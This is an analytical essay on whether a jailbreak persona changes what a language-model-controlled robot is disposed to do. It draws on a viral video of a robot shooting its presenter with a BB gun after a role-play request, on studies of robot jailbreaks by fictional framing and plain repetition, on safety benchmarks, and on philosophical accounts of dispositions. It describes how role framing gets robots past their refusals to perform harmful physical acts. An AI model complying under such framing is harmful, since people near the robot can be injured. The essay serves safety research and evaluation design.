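# What a jailbreak-induced persona means for a robot controlled by a language model

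## What happens when a robot is talked into playing a villain?

In a robot controlled by a language model, the model processes instructions and sensor data and chooses some or all of the robot's actions. Models of the same kind run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their makers train them to refuse harmful requests. However, a chatbot that refuses a plain request will sometimes grant it when it is presented as part of a story or a role. A chatbot responds with text, but a robot can respond with a movement that injures someone. This raises the questions of whether anything in the robot has changed or only what it did on this occasion, whether a machine can shoot somebody as part of a pretence, and who is legally responsible for the injury.

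In December 2025, the YouTube channel InsideAI released a widely shared video in which the presenter, Jason Howell, faces a humanoid robot holding a BB gun. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* is the fullest written account. The robot appears to be a Unitree G1 and speaks through ChatGPT under the name Max. Howell first invites Max to shoot him, and Max laughs the idea off. When he threatens to switch off all AI, including Max, unless it fires, Max declines to answer. He then asks whether there is any way around its safety features, and Max says there is none. Finally, he asks Max to play a robot that would like to shoot him. Max agrees at once, and a pellet hits him in the chest. Lam (2025), in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded*, reports that Howell was startled but unhurt.

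The video is weak evidence. PC Gamer notes that a human was "helping to send commands", though without interfering with the model's instructions, and does not explain which commands the helper sent. If the helper merely passed on a command to fire that ChatGPT had written, the model chose the shot. But if the helper heard Max agree and then started a ready-made movement, the model only agreed, and a person who knew this was a stunt did the rest. Buckley, in *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation*, an article for the games site Gamepressure, reports that viewers also suspected the clip could join two separate events, because Howell and the robot never appear on screen together. NDTV's *YouTuber's AI Robot Safety Test Turns Shocking* quotes a viewer who remarked that the shot seemed instant. Either editing or a helper triggering the shot would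 explain that.

Even if the clip is genuine, it is a single take, with no comparison run in which Howell simply kept asking. It illustrates the question but can't show how often this happens. The pattern also appears outside YouTube. Barez (2026) writes in *AI robots can go rogue* that the robots he and his colleagues tested rejected plainly malicious commands but stopped refusing when the commands were framed as fiction.

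### From a spoken request to a moving body

Following one instruction all the way through a robot's system helps show what a role could change. In 2023, engineers at Boston Dynamics turned the company's four-legged robot, Spot, into a talking tour guide. The company published an unusually complete description of the system, in which Klingensmith, a principal software engineer there, explained how the parts fit together.

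A visitor says "Hey, Spot!" and asks something. A speech-recognition program turns the sound into text, and a second program writes captions for the camera pictures about once a second. Both texts go to ChatGPT along with the robot's location, a list of nearby places with a line about each, and standing instructions that the engineers wrote. Together these form the model's context, which is all the standing instructions, conversation, sensor reports and stored memory that the model is currently processing. The standing instructions describe commands for walking to a listed place, saying a phrase and asking a question, and the model must answer with exactly one command. Ordinary software then runs the command, using Spot's existing navigation software to move the legs or a text-to-speech service to produce the voice.

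The engineers could change the guide's character by rewriting only the "Personality" line of its standing instructions. In the published version, that line specifies a snarky, sarcastic and unhelpful robot. *ChatGPT Gives Boston Dynamics Robot Dog Personalities* (Evans, 2023) lists others, including a British butler and a Shakespearean actor. Klingensmith compares the model to an improv actor working from a rough script, and how well it stayed in character as the personalities grew more absurd surprised him.

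A role enters this robot as text in the language model's context, alongside the map and the camera captions. Howell supplied his role through conversation, while the Boston Dynamics engineers put theirs in the standing instructions. The navigation software receives only a destination, so if a sarcastic guide and a courteous one both choose the lobby, the robot walks there the same way. Spot's body language didn't come from the language model either. Tracking software found the nearest person and turned the arm toward them, while the gripper opened and closed to the sound of the voice, like a puppet's mouth.

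Other robots follow the same outline. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides it into planning, translation into machine instructions, execution by the hardware, and a feedback loop that returns the outcome to the model. The language model does the planning by turning an instruction into a list of robot commands, which other software carries out.

How much a role can do depends heavily on that list. In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025), the mobile robot's planner can issue only Move, with a distance in millimetres, Turn, with an angle, and Stop. A planner in a villain role could drive this robot into someone, but it has no command for pulling a trigger. Hong (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, gives the model a richer vocabulary of objects and skills, checks every command against a fixed format,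 and never lets the model set a joint angle or a path through space. In both designs, the role can affect which command the planner picks and what it aims the command at, but a given command, such as "Move 500", is the same instruction whatever the role.

In some systems the planner does not even have the only vote on the next step. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) describes SayCan, an influential early design. There the language model gives each candidate step a score for how well it serves the instruction, and the system multiplies this by a second score for how feasible the corresponding skill is in the robot's present situation:

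score of a step = (language model's score) × (feasibility score)

A role can raise or lower the first factor. It can't change the second, but that factor measures whether the robot can carry out a step in its current situation, so it doesn't protect against harmful steps that are easy to do.

In *ALRM* (2026), a system for robot arms, one model plans and another carries out the steps, then sends the planner a summary of what happened. The planner then decides what to do next, and this feedback loop runs until the task is complete or the system reaches a maximum number of steps. A role introduced at the start can therefore still be in the planner's context when it chooses the tenth command, even if nobody has mentioned the role again.

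Many designs add a guardrail, a check outside the planner that can block a command before the robot carries it out. Others let a person interrupt the robot. The robot in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) keeps its low-level safety functions separate from the planner, so that a human can override it however complicated the task is. Such safety functions don't take the conversation as input, so a story told to the planner can't change what they do.

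### Models that move without talking

Some robots control movement with an action model, often called a vision-language-action model, which learns to turn images and instructions directly into movements without a list of ready-made commands in between. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind's robotics team, describes a system with both a planner and an action model. In one example, a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the itinerary and weather forecast, then sends the action model a short instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and produces the motion. It can also write out brief "thoughts" before it moves, such as moving the gripper to the left. If the user had also asked the robot to play a villain, that request would have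 gone to the planner, and the instruction the action model received would still have been about the jacket.

An action model may have no conversational character for a role to replace. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), these models are usually trained first on images and text, then to copy recorded demonstrations, many of them made by people steering a robot remotely. Researchers have only recently begun to explore training action models on human preferences, which does much to shape manner and refusals in chatbots. Training on demonstrations can also damage what the model learned from images and text. *LangForce* (2026) found that a standard action model could no longer converse coherently after its robot training, even when given only text. The paper's own training method preserved the ability, so the loss is avoidable. But a model that has lost the ability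 has very little conversational character for a request to play a villain to change.

A robot can carry out hazardous tasks even when nobody has given its model a persona. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers trained an action model called π0 only on harmless tasks, then tested it on a real robot arm with both those tasks and hazardous versions of them, including one with cleaning products and one with a power outlet. It completed an average of 46.0% of attempts at the harmless versions and 39.6% at the hazardous ones. The model had learned the movements but had never learned to refuse. When the researchers added examples of refusal to the training, hazardous completions fell to 0.4%, and the model did as well on the harmless tasks as before. They warn against reading too much into a low completion rate alone, because the arm may have attempted the task and failed, for example by dropping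 a bottle partway through.

The planner and the action model have recently become less distinct. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to a two-armed robot and had them set gripper positions or joint angles directly from camera images. In this setup, the model that converses also steers the arm, so a role in its context can affect every movement it commands. The models refused far less often than in text, with little or no adversarial prompting, so a robot may do harm without being given a villain role.

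### What a role changes and what it leaves alone

A language model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. A prompt does not change them. When Howell asked Max to play a robot that wanted to shoot him, his request added a sentence to ChatGPT's context but left its weights unchanged. The same weights can produce very different output in a different context, which is how one model could have Spot play a butler on one tour and a Shakespearean actor on the next.

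A persona, the character whose manner, aims and values a model's output expresses at a given time, can come and go in this way. The word describes only the output and leaves open whether anybody is behind it. Training and the maker's standing instructions set a model's or robot's default character, the persona it shows when nobody has asked for another. Max's default is harder to identify because the channel had already cast it as Howell's "AI best friend". The refusals in the video therefore came from a model already playing a role, and they may not show ChatGPT's default character. The last request put a second role in place of the friend, or on top of it.

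A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training would normally make it refuse. One common method is a fictional frame, wording that presents a request as part of a story, film, game or role, but many roles, such as Spot's butler, are not jailbreaks. A jailbreak also differs from deceiving a robot about its surroundings. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places jailbreaks under planning, and attacks that feed false data to cameras and other sensors under perception. If a robot hits a person because its camera missed him, that is a perception failure rather than a jailbreak.

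A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without showing it. Sugar in a dry bowl is still soluble, for example. So a robot that has refused many times to shoot people may still have a tendency to shoot them under other conditions. When Max said it absolutely could not harm Howell, it was making a claim about its own disposition. If the video is genuine, that claim was already false.

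The shot can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the request changed the robot so that it now tends to harm people, at least while the role lasts, and would be dangerous to the camera operator as well as to Howell. Buckley leans toward this reading, writing of an AI that "made the decision" to cause harm. On the second, the robot produced one harmful output while its tendencies stayed the same. It had always been apt to refuse the plain request and to grant it when it was framed as a role, and Howell found wording that worked. *Qué haría un robot controlado por una IA* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper *Información*, comes close to the second reading. It says the system did not "decide" to shoot as a conscious human would, but responded to a different text in which the action seemed permitted.

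The unchanged weights do not settle the matter in favor of the second reading, because the weights and the context together move the arm, and the role can stay in the context long after the shot. The two readings differ on whether Max, still holding the gun and told nothing more about roles, would fire at the next person to walk in.

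## How often does a role change what a robot does, and is the role the cause?

The video of Max shows one request and one shot. To find out whether the role caused the shot, researchers would need to give the same robot the same task many times, with and without the role. Two research teams came close to this in 2024, using models that are now well out of date. In both studies, robots or their planners went along with far more harmful tasks under a role than after a direct request, meaning a harmful instruction with no role or disguise. But both teams also tried other wordings without a role, which worked nearly as well, and on some models better.

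### Fiction against plain repetition

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested three systems at the University of Pennsylvania. These were Unitree's Go2, a commercial robot dog that takes spoken commands and appeared to run on GPT-3.5; Clearpath's Jackal, a wheeled vehicle with GPT-4o as its planner; and NVIDIA's Dolphins, a language model that takes in driving video and proposes what a car should do. They wrote seven harmful tasks for each system, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit for the robots, and ignoring a stop sign for the driving model. They tried each task five times with each kind of wording, for 35 trials per kind on each system. The table gives the number of successes.

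| System | Direct request | Fictional frame made for chatbots | Fictional frame suited to the robot | Request repeated with less detail, no role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | 3 | 17 | 35 | 34 |
| Jackal | 1 | 5 | 35 | 32 |
| Dolphins | 5 | 9 | 35 | 35 |

These data do not show that a persona was needed to make the robots unsafe. Comparing only the direct requests with the robot-suited fiction suggests that a role turns a mostly safe robot into a wholly unsafe one, but the last column shows a much smaller difference between the fiction and plain repetition. On the Go2, the fiction succeeded in one more trial than repetition did. On the Jackal, it succeeded in three more, all of them attempts at one task, hiding and watching people in a room.

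Robey and colleagues also refined each fictional wording over as many as ten rounds but didn't refine the direct requests, so part of the gap between those two columns may come from the extra effort. Effort can't fully explain the results, though, because the fiction made for chatbots went through just as many rounds and still did badly, while some direct requests succeeded without any refinement. The chatbot fiction tended to be worded as a request for a story rather than an action, or to rely on commands that the robot didn't have.

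Plain repetition isn't a perfect control either. A request with less detail may no longer look harmful, since an instruction to move forward is dangerous only if somebody is in the way. The robot still had the original request in its context, but the model may not have connected the two. Robey and colleagues likewise argue that whether a robot's action is harmful depends on its surroundings, and they conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". That seems too strong for a robot dog that carried out only 3 of 35 plain requests. The results better support a narrower claim, that these robots mostly held back when the request itself stated the harm and mostly went ahead otherwise.

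The Go2 also had a character in the direct-request trials, because Unitree had given it standing instructions to behave coquettishly. The fiction therefore added a second character to the one Unitree had supplied, much as Howell did with Max.

The jailbroken Jackal often went beyond what the team had asked, which might be evidence that the role itself affects behaviour. When they asked it to find weapons, it also suggested how somebody could use ordinary furniture to hurt people. A loss of refusals alone would not obviously explain the extra suggestions. But the team describe this as behaviour of the jailbroken robot in general, and don't compare how often it happened under jailbreaks that used fiction and under those that used plain repetition.

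### What the researchers counted

The team defined success differently for each system. On the Go2, they counted a trial only if the robot physically carried out the requested action. On the Jackal, they counted actions that achieved the target. In the task of choosing where to set off a bomb, that could mean the planner named a location near a person. Dolphins had no car to drive, so they counted written plans that would be dangerous if a vehicle followed them. The evidence that a role can change what a robot physically does therefore comes mainly from the Go2.

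The figure of 35 also makes the evidence look larger than it is. All five of the successes that Dolphins had with direct requests came from the same task, running a stop sign. All five of the Jackal's successes with chatbot-style fiction came from the surveillance task. Attempts at one task evidently tend to turn out alike, so the fifth attempt adds much less than a new task would. A standard correction gives the number of independent trials that such a set is worth:

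effective trials = 35 ÷ (1 + 4ρ)

Here 4 is the number of extra attempts per task, and ρ measures how alike the attempts at one task are, from 0 (no more alike than attempts at different tasks) to 1 (always the same). At ρ = 1, the 35 trials give only as much information as seven independent ones. With 95% confidence, 35 successes in 35 independent trials would rule out a true success rate below about 92%, while seven successes in seven would rule out only rates below about 65%. Since the researchers picked the tasks by hand, even this weaker bound applies only to similar tasks.

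### When the model forgets it is a robot

In the other 2024 study, *BADROBOT*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used many more tasks. They wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions, ranging from injury to sabotage, gave them to language models set up as robot planners, and measured how often their output contained the harmful action. With GPT-4-turbo, the rate was 0.25 for direct requests. Role-play prompts that people had written for chatbots lowered it to 0.03, while a "bad robot" role that fitted the machine raised it to 0.83.

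Zhang and colleagues explain the drop to 0.03 as the result of conflicting instructions. The planner's standing instructions say that it is a robot with an arm and a fixed set of actions, while a role written for a chatbot gives it a different identity. In their account, the model replaced its robot identity with the role, so it might talk like a villain but sent no commands to the arm. If they are right, a model can take on a villainous persona more fully and do less harm as a result, so how strongly the persona shows in a robot's speech is a poor guide to what the robot will do.

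That explanation is inferred from the outputs, and it is somewhat too narrow. The team collected five kinds of chatbot jailbreak, and all five did worse than a direct request, including prompts that mainly dictate the form of the answer. Features of a prompt other than a role could therefore also keep the planner from doing its job.

On GPT-4-turbo, the "bad robot" role clearly raised the rate above the baseline of 0.25. Two approaches that gave the model no role raised it to 0.66 and 0.65, increases about 70% as large as the role's. On GPT-4o, the role raised the rate only from 0.24 to 0.45, less than the two approaches without a role, which reached 0.54 and 0.49.

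For requests to injure people, the category that matters most for a robot holding a weapon, the villain role raised GPT-4o's rate from 0.29 to 0.72. The two approaches without a role also more than doubled it, to 0.78 and 0.73. The role's overall effect on GPT-4o was smaller because it did less in the other categories. It raised the rate for fraud from 0.15 to 0.49 and for pornography from 0.01 to 0.10, while the rate for hateful conduct fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.34. The smaller average therefore does not by itself show that newer models have begun to resist villain roles.

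Those rates come from commands that a model wrote, not from a robot's movements. Zhang and colleagues also connected GPT-4-turbo to a physical robot arm and ran five requests from each of seven categories. The arm carried out harmful commands in 68.57% of evaluations (24 in 35) with their jailbreaks and 22.85% (8 in 35) with direct requests. This is good evidence that the effect carries over from written commands to a physical robot. We can learn little from it about roles in particular, because the team gives one figure for its method without separating out the role.

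A jailbreak that assigns a role usually combines a persona, a situation and instructions about how to respond. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested these parts separately on four open text models. Adding the persona to the other two raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points on average, less than either of the others contributed. The models were small and didn't control robots, but the result is a reason to doubt that the villain persona is the main cause whenever a jailbreak with a villain story works.

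### Current robots with no villain role

The models in the 2024 studies are several generations old, and the best recent evidence comes from tests that involve no villain role. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a set of 92 tasks for a simulated robot arm and 13 for a physical one. The instructions are mostly ordinary, such as putting a cup in a basket, and the danger comes from the scene. The table shows how often each planner caused harm before the team added its own guardrail.

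| Planner | Simulated arm (276 runs) | Physical arm (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 15.38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 15.38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 38.46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 23.08% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 76.92% |

The lowest rate, 9.06%, comes from 276 simulated runs, while the highest, 76.92%, is 10 of 13 runs on a physical arm, so the two are not directly comparable. There were so few physical runs that the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is a single run.

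Zhu and colleagues also define harm broadly, to include potential harm. By their definition, a robot causes harm if it strikes the table or carries a drink over a laptop, even if nothing spills. Part of the harm from Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna came from clumsy movement rather than bad choices. The team kept GPT-6 Luna off the physical arm because it had moved the arm unpredictably in early tests.

The breakdown by type of task is more useful than the totals for judging the effect of a role. In simulation, the three stronger planners caused harm most often on tasks where the goal was acceptable but the obvious way of reaching it was dangerous. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 31.75% of those runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 52.38%. Failing to steer a cup of milk around a power strip, for example, looks more like poor planning than malice, and it's hard to see how a villain role would contribute. A role should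 matter more on tasks that the robot ought to refuse outright. There the simulated harm rates were 2.30% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11.49% for GPT-6 Astra, 14.94% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82.76% for GPT-6 Luna. A villain role could therefore raise Gemini's rate much more than Luna's, which is already high.

RoboRisk does include some attempts at manipulation, using notes, labels and screens in the scene that carry hostile instructions. Of the current planners tested, only GPT-6.1 Sol acted on any of these instructions, in one of 36 simulated runs. That is encouraging, but a role normally comes from the user, and a robot has more reason to follow its user than a note on a table.

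Changing how a model connects to the world can also reduce refusals, an effect people tend to credit to a role. In tests by Sun and colleagues, seven models refused 73% of requests in text but only 19% when they set gripper positions on a simulated arm. Six of them refused 18% of 612 such trials on a physical robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot. So a robot doing what a chatbot refused to describe is not evidence that a role changed its behavior.

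The transcripts suggest that many of these robots never identified the danger. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In the 174 runs where the physical robot complied, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite those hazards when asked in text. A model that misses a hazard will go ahead with or without a role, and a role can't raise a compliance rate that is already close to 100%. In simulation, the models that steered the arm only ever refused two of the five tasks, stabbing a doll and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. A role can overturn a refusal only on tasks like those. Sun and colleagues used a single wording for each task, so rephrasing a task slightly, without adding a role, might also change these figures.

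### More caution near a person

In RoboRisk, several models became more careful when a person seemed to be physically present. RoboRisk compared simulation with a physical arm on tasks such as moving a blade past someone's hand or placing a knife within a person's reach. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed such tasks safely in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 25 of 36. On the physical arm, both declined without moving, as did Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Grok 4.7 went ahead, and both of its runs counted as harm.

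Zhu and colleagues call this the human-presence gap. When they asked the models why they had declined, the answers cited the cameras' accuracy and calibration. But the same models started work at once when the team replaced the arm on the table with a phone or a power strip and left the cameras unchanged, so the cameras are an unlikely reason. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules take effect when a person is near.

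The evidence is thin. Each model performed each of the two physical tasks only once, and the physical instructions did not exactly match the simulated ones. Gemini 4 Argon had already left 17 of 18 simulated handovers unfinished, so its caution on the physical arm was not new. The "person" was also a half-body mannequin, so the finding is about what the models took to be a person. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' tests with a doll, 35 of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real baby.

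If a robot holds back because its model treats the hand in front of it as real, a fictional frame could remove that caution by changing what the model treats as fact, without making its character worse. Zhu and colleagues could have tested this by truthfully telling the models that the hand was fake, but they chose not to because they did not want to bypass the models' safety rules.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

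No known test from 2026 gives a current robot the same harmful task with and without a role. Researchers could easily run one in some existing set-ups. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) describes a simulated patient room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, where the model receives one harmful instruction per trial and must either refuse or choose from 11 robot skills. The standing instructions give the model the role of attendant, and a researcher could replace that role without changing the rest of the simulation. The benchmark evaluates plans rather than movement, so researchers would have to repeat the most important cases on a physical robot.

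A useful experiment would separate the persona from the story around it. That takes four versions of each request: a plain one, one with a villain persona only, one with a fictional situation only, and one with both. If *h* stands for the share of trials in which the robot attempts the harmful act, then

effect of the persona within a story = *h*(persona and story) − *h*(story only)

The same subtraction without the story, *h*(persona only) − *h*(plain), shows whether a villain persona has any effect on its own. The two results may well differ, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that each part's effect depended on which other parts were present.

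Two more conditions would guard against mistakes that are easy to make when interpreting the 2024 results. One is a harmless role of about the same length, such as a butler, because any change of character might make the model less likely to refuse. The other is plain repetition with no role, which worked almost as well as fiction on the Go2. Every condition should get the same amount of drafting, and every role should leave the model aware that it is controlling a robot, or the experiment may just reproduce the drop to 0.03.

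The tasks should be ones the robot sometimes refuses, so that the refusal rate can rise or fall. People who judge the recordings should not know which wording the robot received, and should record refusals separately from failed attempts.

The experiment would also have to be much larger than earlier ones. Suppose a robot attempts the harmful act in half of the trials with the story alone, and the persona adds 12.4 percentage points, as it did on average in the text models. Detecting that difference would take roughly 250 independent trials in each condition, by the usual standards of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. An experiment with seven tasks tried five times each would very probably miss it.

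If the villain role led to more attempts than the butler role and the plain repetition, the villain's character would have contributed to the increase. If all three led to about the same number, a second request in different words would be enough to explain the shot in Howell's video.

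## What would count as a changed disposition?

Even if that experiment showed that the villain role caused the shot, we still wouldn't know whether the role gave the robot a new disposition or only triggered an old one. Philosophers have argued about this distinction for decades, mostly using glasses, wires and poisons as examples, and much of their work also applies to robots.

### The simple account and its counterexamples

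The simplest account defines a disposition with a conditional sentence:

a thing is disposed to do M when C if and only if it would do M if C obtained

Here C is the trigger and M is the response. If a home robot would hand over a knife if somebody asked for one, it has a disposition to hand over a knife when asked. On this account, a claim about a disposition is incomplete without the trigger. Max could therefore have no disposition to shoot when simply invited to, but still have a disposition to shoot when given a role.

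Lewis writes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that C. B. Martin decisively refuted the simple account, in an argument published in 1994. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that cuts the power to a live wire the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. Suppose that a home robot runs on a model that obeys any order, but a service on the maker's computers monitors requests and switches the robot to a stricter model whenever it detects a violent one. The robot's disposition to obey violent requests would be finkish, because making such a request would trigger the switch that removes it.

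Lewis argues that a fink can act in time even if the response begins as soon as the trigger arrives, because many responses take time and can be stopped partway. A circuit breaker, for example, lets current start to flow but can cut it off before it electrocutes anyone. A robot arm also takes a moment to reach a person, so the service could intervene before it does.

Martin's device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live when something touches it. On one reading of the video, Howell's request similarly changed the robot, giving Max a tendency to shoot and then immediately triggering it. In that case, "Max would shoot if asked in this way" would have been true before the request, even though Max did not yet have the tendency. But it would also have been true if Max had the tendency all along, so we can't use the simple account to decide which reading is right.

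Mark Johnston, in 1992, and Alexander Bird, in 1998, raised a different problem. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a fragile glass sits inside packing material. The glass is still disposed to break when struck, but the packing would prevent it. Johnston calls something like the packing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote. Unlike a fink, which removes the disposition, a mask leaves it in place and blocks its effect. A guardrail can mask a planner's tendency. If the planner writes a command to shove someone and the guardrail blocks it, the planner still has the tendency, and the next such command will go through if somebody switches the guardrail off.

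A thing can also give the response without having the disposition. Handfield and Bird describe an iron pot attached to a grenade that explodes when anyone strikes the pot. The pot would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. The human helper in Howell's video may have caused the robot to fire, as the grenade causes the pot to break, in which case the robot would fire when asked without being disposed to do so.

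### A basis for the disposition

Lewis's own account adds what he calls a causal basis, which in a glass would be something like its molecular structure. In simplified form, a thing is disposed to do M when C occurs if it has a property B of its own such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause M. On this account the wire counts as live, because current would flow if it stayed connected.

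Lewis also requires B to be everything about the thing itself that contributes to the response. Without this condition, a glass that had only part of what it needs to break would wrongly count as fragile before it was struck, if striking it would instantly supply the rest. The condition matters for robots because a role could likewise supply something that was missing.

In *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser argues that Lewis's account solves the problem of finks but not of masks, since a glass in packing keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. Lewis would include the absence of masks in the trigger, so that a poison is something disposed to kill a person who takes it without the antidote. He suspects that the choice between this and talk of masks is only a matter of "book-keeping".

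But the choice can matter in practice. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, objects that nobody could list every antidote in advance. A robot maker that promises its product will never hurt anyone "unless jailbroken" likewise can't list every jailbreak in advance. Any input that gets past the refusals counts as a jailbreak, so no failure to refuse could break the promise. It would be more informative for the maker to state which inputs it had tried and how often the robot refused.

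### Which thing has the disposition?

Lewis requires the basis of a disposition to be intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the thing itself, not its surroundings. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he has a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but Lewis attributes the protective disposition to the brother. By the same reasoning, a robot isn't safe if a supervisor has to cancel its harmful commands, because the disposition to be careful belongs to the supervisor.

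Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions depend on surroundings. For example, a robot with a key card can open the medicine cupboard until somebody changes the lock. Neither the robot nor the card has changed, so if the robot has lost a power, that power depended partly on the lock. Park disputes McKitrick's conclusion but calls her definition and six examples a strong case.

A language model's context lies outside its weights. On McKitrick's view, then, we could say that the model itself became disposed to cause harm when a role entered its context. On Lewis's view, we should instead say that the model and its context together acquired the disposition. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, but the second makes it easier to track what has changed, as long as we always say whether we mean the model alone or the model with its context.

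Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, distinguish the dispositions of a nuclear reactor's parts from those of the larger system. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. So is the uranium together with its raised safety rods, although a fail-safe mechanism would drop the rods in time. But the system of uranium, rods and fail-safe has no such disposition if the mechanism works. These statements don't conflict, because each is about a different object. For a robot, we can ask about the dispositions of the weights, the model with its context, or the whole machine.

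Howell's last request did not change the weights. If the video is genuine, the weights already disposed the model to respond to a context containing that request with a command to fire, or at least with agreement. In Lewis's terms, the basis was already there and the request was the trigger. The disposition remains after the conversation ends. Further training can change a model's dispositions, as the added examples of refusal did in *HazardArena*.

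The model with its context may have changed, because the context now includes the role. The weights supplied part of the basis for firing at people, and the role may have supplied the rest, as in Lewis's example of the glass with the missing part. To find out, we need a trigger other than the role itself, such as a later plain request to fire or a new person entering the room. If the robot would not have fired in response to that trigger before the role but would now, the model with its context has acquired a disposition to fire.

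The whole robot also includes its body, stored memory, standing instructions and guardrails. Its dispositions can stay the same when those of the model with its context change, for example if a guardrail blocks every shove the planner orders. Disabling the guardrail can change the robot's dispositions even if the model and its context stay the same.

### Four requests to a home robot

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different actions. We can therefore say that a disposition of the model with its context has changed if the same trigger now produces a given response with a different probability.

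Suppose two home robots, A and B, behave identically when they have no role. Their owners ask them to play a robot that enjoys shoving its owner. In each trial, a researcher starts a new conversation, either assigns the role or doesn't, and makes one of four requests. One is to shove the owner, which is part of the game when the robot has the role. The other three use the same plain words with or without the role. The table gives made-up probabilities that each robot carries out each request.

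| Request | Either robot, no role | Robot A, with role | Robot B, with role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shove the owner | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Lock a visitor in the bathroom | 3% | 3% | 70% |
| Drop a laptop down the stairs | 5% | 6% | 75% |
| Switch off the freezer overnight | 4% | 4% | 65% |

Both robots are far more likely to shove the owner when the request is part of a game (90%) than when it is plain (2%). This doesn't show that a disposition has changed, because the trigger has changed too. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and moving it from one to the other doesn't change its dispositions. Similarly, a robot could have been disposed from the start to shove the owner rarely when asked plainly and often when asked as part of a game.

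For the other three requests, the trigger is the same with and without the role. Robot A responds almost exactly as before. Robot B now usually does what it used to refuse, and since its weights are the same, the difference must come from what the role added to its context. So only robot B's results support the claim that the model with its context has a changed disposition.

Robot B's weights always had a tendency to lock visitors in after a role like this one, so we could treat the role as part of a longer trigger for robot B too. That describes the weights, but the model with its context already contains the role when the visitor arrives, and it now responds to a plain request in a way that it didn't before.

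Robot A might also have changed in one narrow respect. The table doesn't show how it would respond if someone later made a plain request, outside the game, for it to shove the owner. If it complied then too, it would have acquired a new tendency, but one limited to a single act. That would look more like the robot still acting on a permission from the game than a change of character.

A simple measure captures the difference between the two robots:

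spread = average, over the acts outside the role, of (probability with the role − probability without it)

This is about 0.3 percentage points for robot A and 66 for robot B. An average over all four requests would be misleading, because robot A's would rise from 3.5% to about 26% even though almost all of the increase comes from the one act the role described.

### Testing for a changed disposition

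Four tests follow from this account. They check whether the behavior spreads to harms outside the role, persists over later turns, resists correction, and returns to normal when somebody clears the context. Researchers can run all four without deciding who, if anyone, the character is.

The test for spread needs a role that covers only some harmful acts, and the role of a robot with no rules covers all of them. If a robot given that role starts granting plain harmful requests, its model and context have a changed disposition, but it may simply be following a very broad instruction. A stricter test involves no harmful request. Researchers could ask the robot to carry laundry past a visitor and record whether it barges into them. The jailbroken Jackal's unrequested suggestions would be this kind of result if a comparison showed that the role had caused them.

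A disposition persists between the occasions when it shows, so researchers should test whether the change lasts. They could assign the robot a role, give it ten harmless chores without mentioning the role again, and then make a plain harmful request. If the robot refuses as often as it did before it was given the role, the change has worn off, even if the text of the role is still in its context. Varying the number of chores would show how quickly the effect fades. Each trial needs a new conversation because an earlier harmful request could affect the robot's response to a later one.

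The owner could test resistance to correction by telling the robot that the game is over and that it must not hurt anybody. If the robot immediately starts refusing again, the role was only weakly established, but the disposition may still have been there. Lewis points out that glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, which does not mean the joint was never fragile. Resistance to correction therefore indicates how firmly the new disposition is established in the model and its context.

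A correction adds text to the context without deleting the role, so it could mask the new tendency instead of removing it. Researchers could check by later mentioning the role in passing, both to the corrected robot and to one that never played it. If only the corrected robot becomes prone to causing harm again, the correction left part of the basis for that tendency in place.

If the weights are the same and no other text from the game remains, clearing the context should return the model to normal, because nothing that affects its output would differ from before. A return to normal therefore doesn't show that the change was unreal while it lasted.

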